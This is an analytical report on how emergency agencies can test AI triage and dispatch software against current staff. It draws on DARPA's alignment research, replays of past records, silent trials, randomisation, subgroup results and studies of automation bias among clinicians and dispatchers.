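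Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed a way to set moral limits alongside technical ones. Engineers of automated vehicles use "operational design domain" to mean, in effect, operating limits. A moral operational design domain also covers what the system ought to do. The paper's simplest example is a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use on nails. SAPEA recommends the idea for crisis management.

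Suppose ambulance software has the data and technical ability to cut a county's average response time by leaving one remote village without cover. If the county has promised every resident an ambulance within a certain time, the plan is morally unacceptable because it breaks that promise, and the software should not be able to choose it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require designers first to define the system's domain explicitly and then to build in constraints that keep the system inside it. To define the domain, designers describe the setting and then find out which moral reasons matter in it, for example through case reviews, interviews and workshops with the people affected. Some constraints are easy to borrow from aviation, where geofencing keeps drones out of certain areas and flight envelope protection blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. A rule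 requiring a minimum number of ambulances in each district would work similarly.

Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and many values are hard to measure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundary will remain imprecise, and they want people to decide when to depart from it, including by ruling out AI altogether in some settings. The idea is therefore most useful for getting an agency to write down its commitments before it buys software, although it does not establish which commitment should take priority when two conflict.

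Keeping these decisions with people also has drawbacks. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* that some decisions must happen within seconds and that human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. They illustrate how hard such decisions can be with the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which one nearby hospital received more than 200 patients with gunshot wounds and a small team had to triage them with minimal resources. If every choice has to wait for one experienced surgeon, some patients may die waiting, even if the surgeon chooses well.

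Human choices are also inconsistent. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* found that physicians used different criteria for rapid triage decisions. Some relied on official checklists or frailty scores, some mentioned the supply of beds and respirators, and several gave weight to their own experience. Two patients with the same injuries could therefore get different priorities depending on who was on duty. People may also leave the choice to software even when they are there to make it. In a triage experiment reported in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, software tuned to experts' stated values proposed which patients it should handle. Two experts found that its explanations took too long to review, so they left those patients to the software without reading the explanations.

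This reply has force, but it is an argument for faster and more consistent decisions, and an agency can sometimes get those without giving an AI authority over moral questions. Officials can settle a trade-off in advance and let software apply it in seconds, as the Italian railway did when it accepted needless stops. Consistency also makes a wrong rule more harmful, because a bad weight in shared software affects the patients of every doctor who uses it, not just those of one doctor with a bad habit.

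### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to build AI for decisions with no agreed right answer. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), sought algorithms that could make such decisions without human approval or supervision. The main setting was military triage, but DARPA said first response and disaster relief had similar problems. One long-term aim was to give soldiers with little medical training access to triage decisions modelled on those of trusted experts.

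Most AI tests compare a system's answers with an answer key, which cannot exist if the experts disagree. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes an alternative used in medical imaging. Radiologists may draw the edge of the same organ in slightly different places. If an algorithm's line usually falls within the spread of their lines, researchers call it comparable to human performance. DARPA's In the Moment program applies this idea to the attributes behind a decision, such as tolerance of risk.

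In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) presented medics with a series of invented triage cases to measure attributes such as how strongly each medic favoured saving the largest number of people. They recorded the spread of each medic's choices, because the same person may choose differently in different cases. They then compared that spread with the spread of the AI's choices to get an alignment score.

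The next step is to tune the AI to those attributes. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. A language model with no special instructions chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When told to give great weight to moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first. Across six attributes and four language models, such instructions raised the share of choices that matched the target from about 50 percent to between 66 and 75 percent.

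Finally, the researchers show the decisions to medical professionals, without revealing whether a person or an AI made them, and ask which decision-maker they would trust with similar choices. In an early study with 32 participants, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. In a later study, alignment on the preference for saving the most lives predicted trust, but alignment on the weight given to survivors' quality of life did not. Alignment on both attributes predicted trust only after the researchers changed their scoring method and reanalysed the data.

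*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, reported clearer results. The 64 participants were military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The four attributes were how far a person prioritises patients who are not to blame for the situation, members of the same unit, personal safety, and searching for more casualties over treating those already found. When participants had to choose between an AI tuned to human attributes and a baseline AI, they chose the tuned one 85 percent of the time, which matched DARPA's target for the programme's second phase. The link between alignment and trust ratings was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, or roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust.

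DARPA's 85 percent target referred to a preference for the tuned AI over a baseline, which could be the same AI with the human attributes switched off. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), published by Kitware, which built some of the AI, instead describes the target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. A medic who would never hand triage to any machine could still prefer the tuned AI to the baseline, so the result doesn't rule out that all 64 participants would have preferred a human colleague to both.

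DARPA had planned to include a human triage professional as a control, but McVay and colleagues presented results comparing only AI systems. Other research does not supply the missing comparison with humans. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions and another in which they preferred to delegate to AI.

Willingness to delegate is also poor evidence that patients would do better if the AI decided. A medic who thinks the thief should wait will probably prefer an AI that makes the thief wait, and that AI will score well even if the wait would be fatal. Cohn and colleagues warn that tuning AI to individuals could amplify their biases, for instance by giving lower priority to severely disabled patients. In Smith and colleagues' own experiment, the 263 participants had no medical training and could not tell whether a choice was medically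 sound, but the odds of a higher trust rating were still 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant.

*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK defence laboratory Dstl, describes British trials of the same approach in October 2025. It suggests that greater confidence in delegating could get more people triaged and treated quickly, but it gives no results. Faster triage saves lives only if the triage is good, and confidence in delegating does not measure the quality of triage.

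DARPA deliberately chose to measure trust. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as willingness to delegate and explains that the programme focuses on human attributes instead of technical measures such as error rates. This suits pure disagreements about values, since no survival figure can show whether a thief deserves to wait for treatment. But most triage decisions also involve facts, such as which patient is bleeding faster and who would survive if treated. An agency can check those judgements against hospital records, and should do so before asking whether staff like the AI's priorities.

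A civilian agency also has to decide whose values the AI should follow. An army may want its software to reflect a particular commander's values, but a county ambulance service could not let priorities change with the medic on duty. The service could tune the AI to its written triage policy and use an alignment score to check that the AI follows it. A high score would show only that the AI applied the policy, so the service would still have to find out how patients fared under it.

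## Comparing the AI with current staff on past and live cases

Before testing an AI, an agency should measure how well its staff make the same decision now, as a baseline. An AI that ranks 85 percent of calls correctly would be better than nurses in a control room where they get 75 percent right, but worse in one where they get 92 percent right. The agency has to measure this before staff see any of the AI's advice, because the advice may change how they decide.

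The baseline should cover both quiet and overloaded shifts, since nurses may decide differently when they are tired and have forty calls waiting instead of four. It should also include how long each decision took, because an AI that is no more accurate than the nurses could still be worth having if it is much faster.

### How accurately people triage

People make many triage errors, even in hospitals. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites research in which emergency departments triaged about 60 percent of patients correctly and under-triaged about 23 percent. It also cites a South Korean study in which experts who reviewed the records disagreed with the original triage in only 14.7 percent of cases. Because error rates vary this much, an agency cannot use another organization's rate as its baseline.

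Most of the evidence for mass-casualty incidents comes from exercises. The most widely used method, Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START), sorts casualties into the four colours with a few quick checks. *METASTART* (2021), a meta-analysis of 32 studies, found that people using START tagged 73 percent of casualties correctly, over-triaged 14 percent and under-triaged 10 percent. Accuracy in the individual studies ranged from 27 to 99 percent. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* found that responders in a series of full-scale exercises correctly tagged 83.6 percent of 1,090 simulated casualties and under-triaged 3.7 percent.

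*The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the baseline should include speed. Police, fire and ambulance crews in England triaged 37 simulated casualties with either a new, very short method or the health service's existing one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.3 percent with the new method and 79.3 percent with the existing one, but the new method took about 10 seconds per casualty, compared with 40 for the existing method on its own. With the new method, every casualty who needed an immediate life-saving treatment received it within seven minutes. In the single run that used only the existing method, the last such casualty waited 23 minutes. Practice may explain some of the difference, because crews saw the same casualties in new positions in later runs.

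The organisers of such an exercise decide the correct tags in advance, so 80 percent accuracy means 80 percent agreement with the organisers. It does not measure how many patients would have lived. Data from real incidents could show that, but few researchers have managed to study them. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* describes one study of a train crash, in which START over-triaged heavily and its tags agreed poorly with what patients needed. START gave a red tag to every patient who needed one, but the confidence interval for that result ran from 16 to 100 percent, the same as for two correct tags out of two. Researchers have also tested triage rules on the records of hundreds of thousands of trauma patients, but *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a guideline review, notes that those patients were not in mass-casualty incidents.

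An agency that wants to hand part of mass-casualty triage to an AI will therefore have a weak baseline, so it should put its own crews and the AI through the same exercises. The baseline for everyday calls can be much stronger, because the agency can track thousands of those patients to hospital.

### Choosing the measures

Suppose 1,000 people call and 100 of them have an emergency. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 emergencies that a system rates as emergencies, and specificity is the share of the other 900 calls that it rates as less urgent. Missing an emergency is called under-triage, and sending an emergency response when none is needed is called over-triage. The table compares two invented systems on these calls.

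| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Needless emergency responses, out of 900 | 90 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| All calls rated correctly | 89% | 81.5% |
| Total harm if both errors count equally | 110 | 185 |
| Total harm if a missed emergency counts ten times as much | 290 | 230 |

System A has higher overall accuracy, and it is the better system if a missed emergency and a needless response are equally bad. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, System B is better. The ranking changes when a missed emergency is given six times the weight of a needless response, where both systems score 210. Officials should set this weight before anyone sees the results, because otherwise someone could easily choose one that favours the system they already want to buy.

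Percentages for under-triage and over-triage are hard to compare because authors divide by different totals. System A misses 20 of 100 emergencies, which is 20 percent of emergencies but 2 percent of all 1,000 callers, and a vendor could honestly report either figure. The American College of Surgeons has suggested tolerating 5 percent under-triage and 25 to 35 percent over-triage for trauma patients. System B gives a needless emergency response to 180 callers, which is 20 percent of the 900 callers who do not need one and 65 percent of its 275 emergency responses. The first percentage would meet the over-triage limit and the second would not, so a contract that sets a tolerance has to state which total the percentage is based on.

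When cases fall into more than two categories, the agency needs results for each category. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a study of 100 trauma patients in which the triage system START correctly classified 80 percent of those who belonged in green and none of those who belonged in yellow.

Calibration matters when software gives a probability instead of a category. A system is well calibrated if, among the calls it rates at a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent turn out to be emergencies. Software can put calls in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance by doubling every risk estimate. This error would do no harm if the software only ranked the queue. But if officials have decided that an ambulance should go whenever the risk is above 10 percent, the software would send ambulances to callers whose real risk is just over 5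 percent.

### Replaying old records

The cheapest test is to run the AI on past cases and compare its choices with those of staff. The AI should be given only the information staff could have had at the time. Dispatch records often contain later corrections, such as a fixed address or a diagnosis added after the patient reached hospital, and an AI that uses these will appear to make better decisions than it could have made at the time. The test cases should also be more recent than the cases used to train the AI, because in real use it will handle cases that arise after its training.

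Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, ran a large comparison of this kind in the emergency departments of six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They asked 574 triage nurses to predict whether each adult patient would be admitted, and collected predictions for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. Their model, trained on visits from 2019 to 2023, also predicted admission, using data that included the patient's age, vital signs, history and triage notes.

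| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Model, predicting admission at a probability of 30% or more | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Model, predicting admission at a probability of 50% or more | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% |

At the 30 percent threshold, the model beat the nurses on both sensitivity and specificity, so it did better however the two kinds of error are weighted. Of the thresholds reported, 50 percent gave the highest accuracy, but the model missed more than half of the admissions at that setting. It would be better than the 30 percent threshold only if a missed admission were less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most patients go home. Predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right 80.6 percent of the time, almost as often as the nurses were.

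Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve accuracy, which was 86.2 percent for the combination and 86.7 percent for the model alone. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* calls this surprising and takes it as a sign that the model was a strong predictor by itself. But the model already relied on nurses' judgement, because its inputs included the urgency score a nurse had just given the patient and the notes a nurse had just typed. The researchers also combined the predictions crudely, counting each nurse's yes or no as a vote without recording how sure the nurse was.

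Admission is also an imperfect standard for the correct decision, because doctors decide whom to admit. The model therefore learned to predict what doctors at these hospitals do, which may differ from what patients need. The study is good evidence that software can forecast demand for beds, but much weaker evidence that it can identify who should be seen first.

A comparison that treats staff decisions as the correct answers can show that an AI imitates staff, but not that it is better than they are. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with the triage decisions of 25 emergency physicians on 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models gave the same urgency level as the physicians in 61.7 percent of cases. The study defined the physicians' decisions as correct, so it counted every disagreement as the model's mistake,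 including any in which the model was right. The models it tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT-5, have since been superseded, and an agency has to test the version it plans to use.

Invented cases avoid that problem because clinicians can agree on the answers beforehand. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways, and tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on them. The tool under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies. Such tests are a good, cheap way to find dangerous failures. They cannot show what error rate an agency should expect, because real calls are less orderly than written cases and include emergencies in different proportions.

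### Silent running

The next step after the replay is silent running, in which the AI works on live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, describes this as testing in the intended setting without affecting care or operations. Hospitals also call it shadow mode. In one example from England's health service, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, software read chest X-rays without showing radiologists its findings. The team later reviewed the output and used it to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

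*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live data include the real mix of cases and variation in how staff collect information, which old records may not. Running the AI silently in a control room would also show whether it answers in time. A correct ranking is useless if it arrives forty seconds after the nurse has sent the ambulance, so the agency should count it as a failure. It should also count as failures any calls on which the software gives no answer because a data feed has dropped.

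For each case, the agency should save the AI's output, the time, the software version and the data it had, along with what staff chose and when. It should hide the output from both the nurse and the supervisors on shift, because a supervisor who sees it may hint at it to the nurse.

No recognised rules govern this comparison. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals vary greatly in how they run silent trials and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, also found that silent trials are not standardised. An agency therefore has to write its own plan, and should do so before the trial starts, including what result would count as failure.

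Tests of AI triage with real patients are still rare. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that followed real primary care patients from the start and found four. All four tested fixed rules or decision trees, and none tested a machine learning system or language model.

Under-triage in the four studies ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent and over-triage from 8 to 29 percent, but the lowest and highest under-triage rates measure different things. The study with 2 percent counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The one with 17.2 percent counted every patient whom the software rated as less urgent than a nurse did, and 97.6 percent of the software's advice was still classed as safe. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and got an under-triage rate of 5 percent,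 with a confidence interval from 0 to 92 percent. They describe the pooled figures as a source of hypotheses only. None of the studies followed patients to find out whether bad advice had harmed them.

Somewhat more evidence comes from emergency departments. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviews six studies. The largest, with 22,272 patients in China, reported that a machine learning system cut mis-triage from 1.2 to 0.9 percent, or three fewer errors per thousand patients. The review's summary wrongly gives 8.9 percent as the largest reduction in mis-triage. In the review's table, that figure is the under-triage rate of a symptom-checking app.

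### Two striking results

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits. The study compared three groups of 6,000 adults at one Istanbul hospital over 23 days in 2024. Nurses triaged one group with Infermedica, commercial software that suggests an urgency level from a patient's symptoms, and each of the other two with an established manual method. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61 percent lower with the software than with the Manchester Triage System, one of the manual methods. If that were right, the software could save more lives than most other changes to an emergency department.

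The details are too inconsistent to support it. The paper describes the allocation of patients as randomised but the study as observational. Its ethics approval came seven months after the data collection and covers an analysis of routine records, with no intervention beyond standard care. But the nurses had 24 hours of training in three triage systems, none of which was the hospital's standard three-colour method.

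The number of deaths is also puzzling. The text and tables do not give it, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs only from 0.32 to 0.47, and an interval that narrow requires many deaths. It implies roughly 500 among the 12,000 patients in the two groups, or about 4 percent. That rate would be surprisingly high anywhere, and it is more surprising here because the study excluded patients who arrived unstable or needed immediate life-saving treatment.

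The groups also seem to have differed from the start. The paper places 20 percent of the Manchester patients in its highest risk category, compared with 9.9 percent of the Infermedica patients. It based these categories on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, which a fair random draw of 6,000 people per group should have balanced closely. If the Manchester patients were sicker, more of them would have died under any triage method. In another table, the paper lists 57 triage errors among the 6,000 Infermedica patients, although reviewers read only 300 of their charts. The stated error rate of 0.93 percent would mean about three errors in 300 charts.

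Boğa cautions that the study cannot firmly establish cause, but its problems go beyond that. An agency should give the mortality result no weight unless it can obtain the death counts and an explanation of how patients entered each group.

The other result comes from *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the researchers' AI decided correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 66 percent for people with experience of disasters. The 61 participants, recruited through social media and personal contacts, were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 people whom the paper calls stakeholders in rescue or relief work.

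Participants in the study labelled tweets and images rather than commanding a response. Each scenario was a series of five tasks. Participants first judged whether a tweet with a picture was informative, then what kind of humanitarian matter another one showed. In the last three tasks, they rated how bad the damage looked in a photograph, a satellite image and a drone image. Their answers were checked against the labels already attached to three public collections of images. The AI had been trained on thousands of other examples from the same collections, labelled under the same conventions, such as counting mild damage as "little or no damage", while the participants had a short tutorial. Dcruz and colleagues describe the labels on the tweets as noisy.

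The victims scored about as well as the stakeholders, at 65.8 and 65.2 percent, which suggests that the task made little use of professionals' knowledge of running a response. The AI's figures also conflict. The paper reports a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios but an average score of 1.4. With that many perfect scores, the average would be at least 4.6, even if every other scenario had received the lowest possible score of −5. The result may show that software can sort images quickly in the way its trainers intended, but it provides almost no evidence about whether software can decide where to send a rescue crew.

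A fair comparison would test the AI against the people who now make the decision, give those people their usual information and tools, and judge both by a standard that does not come from either side's training.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even good records show only what followed the choice staff made, not what would have followed a different one. Suppose a nurse sent the only ambulance to a man with chest pain, and the AI would have sent it to a woman who had fallen. The record shows what happened to both patients after the nurse's choice, but not what would have happened to them under the AI's. If the man lived, the ambulance may have saved him, or he may have had indigestion and not needed it. A larger archive does not solve this missing-outcome problem.

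Gaps in past records can make good decisions look bad. A patient whom staff treat at once may recover so well that he appears from the record never to have been in danger, and a careless analyst would count him as over-triaged. A depot's records show how much water it handed out, but if it ran out at noon, they do not show how many people came that afternoon, so an AI trained on those records will underestimate how much water the town needs.

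Analysts can fill part of the gap by applying off-policy evaluation to old records, which *AI as an intervention* recommends doing before any live trial. The method relies on staff having treated similar cases differently. Suppose nurses sent an ambulance immediately to one in four elderly callers who had fallen but could talk, and the AI would send one immediately to all of them. The analyst counts each caller who got an immediate ambulance four times, so that these callers represent the whole group. In general, each case gets a weight of 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that staff would make the choice they made.

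The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the nurses' reasons were recorded. If nurses sent ambulances to callers who sounded confused without recording why, the callers who got one were sicker than the rest and cannot stand in for them. If nurses never sent an ambulance to a given kind of caller, *q* is zero and there are no cases to weight.

Only the staff's choice takes effect during silent running, so an agency still cannot learn whether more people would have survived under the AI's choices. Silent running works well for testing predictions about facts that do not depend on the choice, because the agency can check them directly. A river floods or stays within its banks whatever the software predicted, and a hospital test may show whether the man had a heart attack however quickly the ambulance came.

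Experienced clinicians or logisticians can do a blinded review of the cases on which the AI and the staff disagreed. They see both proposed decisions and the information available at the time, but aren't told which decision came from the AI. They also should not know how the case ended, since a death makes almost any decision look worse. (The reviewers in Boğa's study took outcomes into account.) The agency should add a sample of cases on which the AI and the staff agreed, because both may have been wrong.

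Experts can spot a blunder, such as leaving a patient with obvious signs of a stroke at the back of the queue. But they can only give an opinion about what would have happened, and they may share the staff's training and mistaken beliefs. If an AI has found a useful pattern that no clinician knows, blinded reviewers may mark decisions based on it as errors.

Randomisation deals with the gap most directly. The agency randomly assigns each case to follow either the AI's choice or the staff's choice, then compares the two groups' outcomes. With enough cases, the groups will be alike on average, even in things nobody recorded, so a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the choices. A trial cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient under the other choice, but the agency only needs to know which way of deciding does better overall.

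When calls compete for the same ambulances, it is better to randomise whole shifts or districts than individual calls. If calls were randomised individually, an ambulance sent on the AI's choice would be unavailable for a call in the other group, which would make the comparison misleading. Because the AI has real authority during its share of the trial, randomisation should come after silent running and cover only choices that reviewers consider reasonable either way, such as the order of two low-priority calls that the nurse and the AI rank differently. It should not include calls for someone who has stopped breathing. Trials in which staff see the AI's advice before deciding can also use randomisation, but they measure how well staff and the AI perform together.

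### Results for each group and on another agency's data

An AI can do better on average than the staff it replaces and still do worse for some groups. For example, a county's average response time could improve while a remote village loses its ambulance cover. *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, an opinion article by the paramedic Emily James in Disaster Recovery Journal, warns that such losses can go unnoticed when nobody has to report response times by area.

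*Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* lists a Dutch protocol for ambulance crews that missed 21.6 percent of severely injured patients overall, but 38.6 percent of those over 65. If the overall figure includes the older patients, as the labels suggest, the protocol missed about 14 percent of the rest.

Published studies seldom give an agency this information. None of the four studies in Alamoudi and colleagues' review compared triage accuracy between social groups, although three recorded patients' age and sex. Nover and colleagues' model used race as an input, but their main tables do not report its accuracy by race. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists the use of ChatGPT Health in languages other than English as something still to be tested.

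An agency should require results by place, language, income and ethnicity, with the number of cases beside each. An article in Disaster Recovery Journal proposes much the same list. The agency should then compare the AI's results for each group with current staff's results for the same group. An AI that misses 12 percent of emergencies among callers who need an interpreter, and 8 percent among others, is treating them unequally. But if nurses now miss 20 percent among callers who need an interpreter, the AI would still be an improvement for them. The agency might reasonably let the AI make binding decisions and keep working to reduce the difference. If nurses miss only 9 percent, the agency should not let the AI decide calls that need an interpreter.

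Control rooms rarely ask callers about income or ethnicity. They can estimate both from the address and census data, though this works badly in mixed neighbourhoods and for people who are away from home. Language is easier to record because staff can log each use of an interpreter. If the software works from a transcript, the agency should also check transcription errors by language and accent, since these errors can affect the ranking.

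Subgroup results can also be wrong because the answers used to judge the AI are wrong. James cites a widely used American health algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to measure their need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally sick, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. It would have looked accurate for everyone if it had been tested against costs. An ambulance service could repeat the mistake if it judged an AI against past response priorities.

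Finally, evaluators should test the AI on another agency's data without retraining it. Software can learn local habits that don't apply elsewhere, such as one hospital's practice of admitting every patient with a certain complaint. Abdalhalim and colleagues report no external validation for any of their six studies, and the Mount Sinai hospitals all belong to one health system. An agency that buys a finished product can run this test on its own records, a kind of local evaluation that McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. If the agency built the software itself, it needs to borrow records from a neighbouring agency.

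An AI that performs poorly on a neighbouring agency's calls may still be suitable for use at home, where local habits have not changed, but the poor results show how it may behave when conditions change. During a large flood, for example, an agency may take calls for the next county, from callers it does not usually serve and about roads that are new to its software.

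## Testing staff and AI together

An AI that ranks calls better than nurses do may still fail to improve a control room, because nurses may follow its advice when it is wrong or dismiss it when it is right. An agency therefore has to measure how well staff decide with the AI's advice, as well as how well the staff and the AI each perform alone.

### How people misuse automated advice

Automation bias takes two forms, commission errors and omission errors (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*). In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. For example, a nurse sends the ambulance to a man with indigestion because the software ranked him first, although another caller has just described a stroke. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no prompt. If the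 software usually flags strokes, the nurse may listen less carefully to a call that it has not flagged.

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Correcting one mistake can worsen the other, since a nurse who learns to distrust the software will reject more of its good recommendations along with the bad ones.

The idea of automation bias came from research on aircraft cockpits, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical reasoning. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, reports that two-person crews in flight simulators were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone, so a second nurse at a control room desk may not help much. Holding people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy could reduce the bias. People also did better when researchers told them about the bias and urged them to verify the system's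 output.

Omission errors are harder to notice than commission errors because nothing appears on the screen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less often and for less time.

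False alarms did not have the same effect. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. They could apparently check a flagged spot and dismiss it, but nothing prompted them to search an unflagged image harder. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, an agency that tests only how staff respond to wrong alerts could miss the more dangerous problem of staff overlooking what the AI fails to flag.

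### Experiments with doctors

Doctors do not necessarily diagnose better when they have access to an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access and 74 percent for those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

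The way the software presents its advice may explain part of that gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same kind of cases but gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and point out disagreements. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. Those who answered on their own first scored 75 percent, the comparison figure for the trial, and 82 percent after consulting the AI. Some of that group's improvement could reflect a second look at the case, and their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 percent of cases after they consulted the AI.

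Sánchez describes a trial that, unlike the previous two, was designed to test bad advice. Its 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Researchers planted serious errors in the chatbot's advice to one group on three of six cases and gave the other group error-free advice. The group with the planted errors reasoned less accurately. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 percent of participants chose to consult the chatbot.

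Bad advice still misled physicians who had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so it overstates the harm if the good advice raised scores. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI. Some of their apparent trust in AI may therefore be trust in advice from any source.

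Staff doing disaster triage also work under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when a display summarised the case and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. Neither display slowed them down. The clinicians were sharply divided about the recommendations, which some used to check their own decisions and others worried would bias them.

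One common safeguard is to make staff commit to a choice before they see the AI's recommendation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. But Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders. These findings are compatible, because deferring to an AI helps or hurts depending on whether the AI is usually better or worse than the person. In a control room, the safeguard also adds seconds to every call.

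The clearest success is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the standard way or with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Sánchez suggests, as an untested explanation, that a radiologist can check a marked spot just by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. If that is right, dispatch software should show the nurse the caller's words that triggered the alert as well as a priority score.

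None of these experiments involved incident commanders, who work in teams and often have hours to decide. Dispatchers have taken part in two randomised trials on real calls.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and then talk the caller through chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service used a machine learning model that analysed calls and, every second, updated its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised 5,242 calls that the model had flagged between September 2018 and December 2019. Dispatchers saw an alert on about half of these calls, while on the rest the software recorded the alert without displaying it.

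Most of the flagged calls did not involve a cardiac arrest, and the researchers excluded others for reasons such as a bystander having already started chest compressions. That left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of them with alerts and 90.5 percent without, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). Recognition took an average of about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

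Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the model detected 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. When dispatchers recognised an arrest after an alert, the alert had appeared about 20 seconds earlier. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Acting on all of them would have increased urgent ambulance dispatches by 1,519, or 2.7 percent, which is about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A service might accept that increase, since early chest compressions can save a life, but a dispatcher who sees one false alarm after another does not see these totals. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study of dispatchers using an automatic vehicle assignment system, also found that trust and transparency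 were critical to using such systems effectively.

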